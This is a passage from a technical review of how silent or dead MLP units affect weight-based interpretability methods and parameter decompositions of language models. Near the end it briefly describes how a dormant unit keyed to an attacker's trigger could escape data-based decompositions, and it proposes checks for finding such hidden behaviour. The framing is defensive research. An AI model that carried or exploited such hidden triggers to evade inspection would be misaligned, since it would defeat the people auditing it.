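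Turner and colleagues then estimated how much each connection affects the model's predictions, using about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, while removing the 70% with the smallest weights did much more damage. Silent MLP units can't be the reason so many connections were unimportant, because the features came from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP layer's output, and silent units add nothing to that output. Two active parts of a network can still have a large connection that rarely matters, for example because other connections outweigh it.

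*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares low-compute methods for finding the connections that matter in a toy model. The methods rank connections by size, by average effect, by average effect weighted toward important targets, or by how often they have any effect. A connection from a silent unit scores zero on every measure except size, so only ranking by size can place it near the top.

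### Methods that score one unit at a time

Projecting a unit's output weights onto the vocabulary gives a word list for that unit alone, so a silent unit can't alter another unit's list. But the silent unit's list still affects any count or average over the layer.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses kurtosis to measure how strongly a unit's scores concentrate on a few words. In Llama-2-7B, a typical unit known to represent a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen units from the same layers. If 70% of a layer's units were silent and had lower kurtosis than all the live ones, a unit at the same rank would be above only two thirds of the live units. The comparison is probably safe for Llama-2, since Singh and Sajjad found almost no silent units in the three layers they checked, but the same comparison could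 be misleading for OPT.

Avrahamy and colleagues use kurtosis to split a unit's weights into several directions, each tied to a narrow set of words. They exclude "glitch tokens", whose vectors received little training, because the extreme lengths of these vectors distort the search. The same precaution would make sense for silent units.

To check the results, they had a language model write texts that match the description of a direction and texts that don't. They then tested whether the unit's activations were higher on the matching texts. A dead ReLU unit would fail this test because it outputs zero on both sets. But a near-dead gated unit might pass, because the difference only has to be consistent, not large. Activations of about 0.0002 on the matching texts and 0.0001 on the others could be enough.

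Gerstner and Schütze measure how similar a unit's input weights are to its output weights. The unit strengthens a direction it detects if the two sets of weights point the same way, and weakens that direction if they point in opposite ways. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of units write to a direction similar to one they read from, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half do.

Units with random weights would lower these shares. Two random vectors with 3,072 entries typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the method would classify a unit with random weights as one whose output is unrelated to its input. In Laguna-XS.2's first layer, 28.6% of units are dead. If the same fraction of a layer's units had random weights, a measured share of 50% would mean 70% of the remaining units.

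The same property would make a large group of noise units visible as a tight cluster where all the cosine similarities are close to zero. Gerstner and Schütze expected a cluster there and found none, which suggests that noise units are rare in the layers they plotted. However, the first layers differed a lot between models, and silent units tend to be most common there.

Weight decay shrinks a dead unit's weights, which reduces its contribution to sums over units. But multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its cosine similarities or the order of its word list. Even if a dead unit's output weights shrink to a thousandth of their usual length, its word list stays the same, so a weight-based study should also report the lengths.

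### What happens to the weights after death

Under the usual form of weight decay, called decoupled weight decay, a dead unit's weights shrink at a rate set by the learning rate $\eta$ and the decay strength $\lambda$. After $t$ steps

$$w_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,w_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda t}\,w_0$$

With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, about 5% of the original size is left after 100,000 steps. If the learning rate falls steadily to zero over those steps, its average is half as large, so 22% is left.

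Leftover weights can be much larger in big models. If the 66-billion-parameter OPT model was trained in batches of two million tokens, 180 billion tokens would take 90,000 steps. Its learning rate peaked at 0.00008, so with $\lambda = 0.1$, even a unit that was dead from the start would keep at least 49% of its initial weight size. The 125-million-parameter model had a peak rate of 0.0006 and would have taken 360,000 steps with batches of half a million tokens. With the same $\lambda$, less than 1% would be left even if the average rate was only a quarter of the peak. Leftover weights may therefore be largest in the OPT models that also have the most silent units.

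Without weight decay, a dead unit's weights stay where they were when it died, apart from a short drift caused by momentum. Turner and colleagues trained their small transformer without weight decay.

Shrinking weights can also revive a unit, depending on its bias. Many training setups don't apply weight decay to biases. If the input weights have shrunk to a fraction $s$ of their size at death, the pre-activation is

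$$z = s\,(w \cdot x) + b$$

As $s$ goes to zero, $z$ approaches the bias. For unit 3 on the input $(1, 1)$, $z$ falls from $-4$ toward $-10$, so the unit becomes even less likely to fire.

A dead unit with a positive bias moves the other way, toward firing. Suppose a unit has input weights $(-3, -3)$ and a bias of 1, and the two entries of each input add up to at least 0.5. Its highest pre-activation is $-1.5 + 1 = -0.5$, so it is dead. Once its input weights shrink below two thirds of their original size, it fires on the smallest inputs and receives a gradient again. This takes about 13,500 steps at the constant learning rate of 0.0003 used above.

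If weight decay also applies to the bias, the whole pre-activation shrinks by the same factor and never changes sign, so decay can't revive the unit. It can't revive a unit in a model without biases either. But if a model has biases that aren't decayed, units that have been dead for a long time should mostly have negative biases, which would be easy to check.

### Noise or traces of learning

There appears to be no published study of the weights of OPT's silent units, though a paper on another subject may include an analysis of them. Lomeli and colleagues made the closest measurement for a language model, finding many units whose gate weight vectors were less than a thousandth of the average length. But length alone doesn't show whether the weights ever held anything useful.

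Several measurements could help separate units that were born dead from units that learned something before they died:

| | Born dead | Died after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | Same as before training | Changed |
| Length, with weight decay | Shrunk over the whole run | Shrunk only since death |
| Input and output weights | Unrelated | May be related |
| Words promoted by the output weights | Random | May share a theme |

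The direction of a unit's weights is the clearest sign of whether it has learned anything, because weight decay changes a vector's length but not its direction. Checking for a change in direction requires a copy of the model from before training. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made this comparison for transcoder features. In one type of transcoder, features that closely matched an MLP unit had turned almost completely away from their starting direction. The others still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs, and many were above 0.8. Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that this remaining similarity makes it less reliable to match features to units by their weights. Dead MLP units could cause the same problem when comparing two models trained from the same starting weights, since the dead units would match without having learned anything.

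Researchers can test the relation between a unit's input and output weights without the initial model. For random vectors with $d$ entries, the squared cosine similarity averages $1/d$. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, $d$ is 9,216, so a typical cosine similarity would be about 0.01. With 25,800 silent units in a layer, the average squared similarity would be accurate to about 1%. If that average were clearly above $1/d$, some of those units would have learned something before they fell silent. An average equal to $1/d$ could mean that the weights are noise, but researchers would first have to check that live units in the same layer score higher.

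A random-looking word list is weaker evidence, because in the first half of the network, where OPT's silent units are, even a useful unit may have output weights that don't correspond to a few clear words. In OLMo-2-7B, Avrahamy and colleagues found that high kurtosis develops during training mainly in the middle and final layers.

Units born dead can also look less random than they are, because their weights tend to point away from the direction the inputs share. In the earlier example of inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared weights of those units are about three times as large along that direction as along any other.

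Most of the silent units in Wild and Anderson's transformer had fired at the start of training, so they belong in the right-hand column of the table. No comparable figure exists for OPT.

### Layers without an activation function

The product matrix in the three-unit example was wrong because it left out the ReLU. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) avoids this error by studying layers without an activation function. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, $(w \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$. Language models with these layers perform only slightly worse than models with SwiGLU.

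For any output direction, the weights of all the units combine into one symmetric matrix $Q$, and the layer's output in that direction is

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$$

where the $q_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$ and the $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a pattern in the input, and its eigenvalue gives the pattern's strength. The formula is exact for every input, unlike the product matrix for a ReLU layer. In one test, an image classifier had learned to say whether a picture resembled a hidden target image or its negative. Pearce and colleagues recovered the target from the weights alone, as the single strongest eigenvector.

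A bilinear layer can still have silent units if the data never vary in certain directions. Suppose a unit has weights $w = (3, 3)$ and $r = (1, -1)$, and the two inputs are always equal. Then $r \cdot x$ is always zero and the unit is silent. Its output is $(w \cdot x)(r \cdot x) = 3x_1^2 - 3x_2^2$, so the analysis gives two strong patterns that cancel on every input in the data. The eigenvectors correctly describe what the unit would do on other inputs, but they don't show that such inputs never occur.

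Unused inputs may have had a similar effect in the image classifiers that Pearce and colleagues studied. Without regularization, some eigenvectors focused on a few outlying pixels, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. Pixels that are blank in almost every image may also have contributed, because the weights attached to a blank pixel get no gradient and so stay close to their random starting values. Adding noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that weight decay also made such features easier to interpret. Both results fit this explanation, since noise gives blank pixels a gradient and weight decay shrinks weights that get no gradient.

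### Decompositions that use data

Parameter decomposition uses data to split all of a network's weights into components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, called APD. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any training input, and each should be simple.

APD's components must add up to the original weights, so a dead unit's weights have to go in at least one of them. The simplicity penalty applies only to the components in use on a given input. Putting the dead weights in a component that is never used therefore adds no penalty, while putting them in a useful component usually makes that component more complex. In principle, APD should separate dead weights from the rest without deleting them.

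*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the computation the method needs. Its version, SPD, splits each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents and predicts how important each one is for a given input. During training, SPD scales down the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. In a toy model with five columns of weights, SPD had 20 subcomponents available. Five matched the columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. However, the toy model used all its weights, so the result doesn't show where SPD would put the weights of a dead unit.

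*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applied a newer version, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD puts whatever part of a weight matrix the subcomponents fail to reproduce into a remainder, whose importance is zero by definition. A dead unit's weights can end up in this remainder or in subcomponents that are never important.

Of the 38,912 subcomponents, only 9,972 were important often enough to count as alive. The researchers deliberately gave the method more subcomponents than it needed, so the other 29,000 or so don't correspond to silent units. None of these three papers appears to have tested the method on a model with known dead units.

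Another approach, L3D, should leave out dead units. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), L3D looks for directions in the weights that reproduce each input's gradient rather than the weights themselves. A dead unit's gradient is zero on every training input, so there is nothing to reproduce for it.

A decomposition can also be right to treat a silent unit's input weights as important, because those weights may keep the unit off. Removing part of a unit's input weights has the same effect as the factor $s$ in the weight decay formula. Removing all the input weights from the unit with weights $(-3, -3)$ and a bias of 1 raises its pre-activation to 1 on every input, so the unit fires. APD and SPD keep all biases in place, so they would have to count those input weights as important.

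Near-dead GELU units create a related problem, because partial ablation can make them contribute. A unit with a pre-activation of $-5$ and no bias outputs almost exactly zero. If an ablation removes 85% of its input weights, the pre-activation rises to $-0.75$ and the output reaches GELU's minimum of $-0.17$. This could happen to some near-dead units in the VPD model, which uses GELU.

This may be one reason why the decomposition isn't very robust. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal would change the output as much as possible. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They suggest that such a search can exploit random noise in unused parts of a network. Near-dead units could be a source of that noise, though Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test this.

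A data-dependent decomposition can also miss weights that matter only on inputs outside its data. If a dormant unit responds to an attacker's trigger that isn't in the data, the unit's weights will have no measured importance and will be grouped with the remainder, which researchers are unlikely to examine. One check would be to delete all the weights classed as unimportant and compare the reduced model with the original on unusual inputs. A large difference would show that some of the deleted weights have a function.

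### Filtering and reporting

Avrahamy and colleagues analyze weights partly because a choice of text can bias the results. Filtering out silent units brings that bias back because it requires a probe dataset, and a unit that responds to something missing from the probe would be removed as noise. Labelling silent units is therefore better than deleting them. Their weights can be left out of a description of what a model ordinarily does, but should stay in a search for hidden behaviour, where weight-only detectors such as the one by Zeng and colleagues can be useful.

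For ReLU layers, there is a simple correction to the product matrix. Let $p_i$ be the share of probe inputs on which unit $i$ fires, and multiply each unit's term by it:

$$\bar J = \sum_i p_i\,v_i w_i^\top$$

This is exactly the slope of the layer's output with respect to its input, averaged over the probe. Silent units drop out because $p_i = 0$, and in the three-unit example the result is the identity matrix. Units that fire on one token in 10,000 nearly drop out too, so the correction is useful for describing typical behaviour but not for finding rare behaviour.

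For other methods, researchers could take these steps:

1. **Count how often each unit fires.** Use a varied probe, and report its size, its sources and the threshold for firing. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) does this before comparing two networks. It records which sample inputs activate each unit and identifies units that never fire, because their records are all identical and say nothing about what distinguishes them.
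2. **Measure the silent units' weights.** Report the lengths of their input and output weights relative to the live units in the same layer, and the signs of their biases. The limit on a unit's pre-activation can then prove that some of them are unreachable.
3. **Run the analysis with and without them.** If a result appears only when silent units are included, it doesn't describe the model's behaviour on the probe.
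4. **Replace their weights with random vectors of the same lengths.** If the result for the whole layer stays the same, the silent units act as noise in that analysis. If it changes, their weights contain some structure, which could come from learning or from the way born-dead units point away from the inputs.
5. **Analyze the silent units separately.** Look for unusually long weights, related input and output weights, or word lists with a clear theme, then search for inputs that activate those units.

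The first step takes the most compute, because it means running the model on millions of tokens. Filtering would remove about five units at most in the Llama-2 layers that Singh and Sajjad checked, but more than 25,000 in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model.
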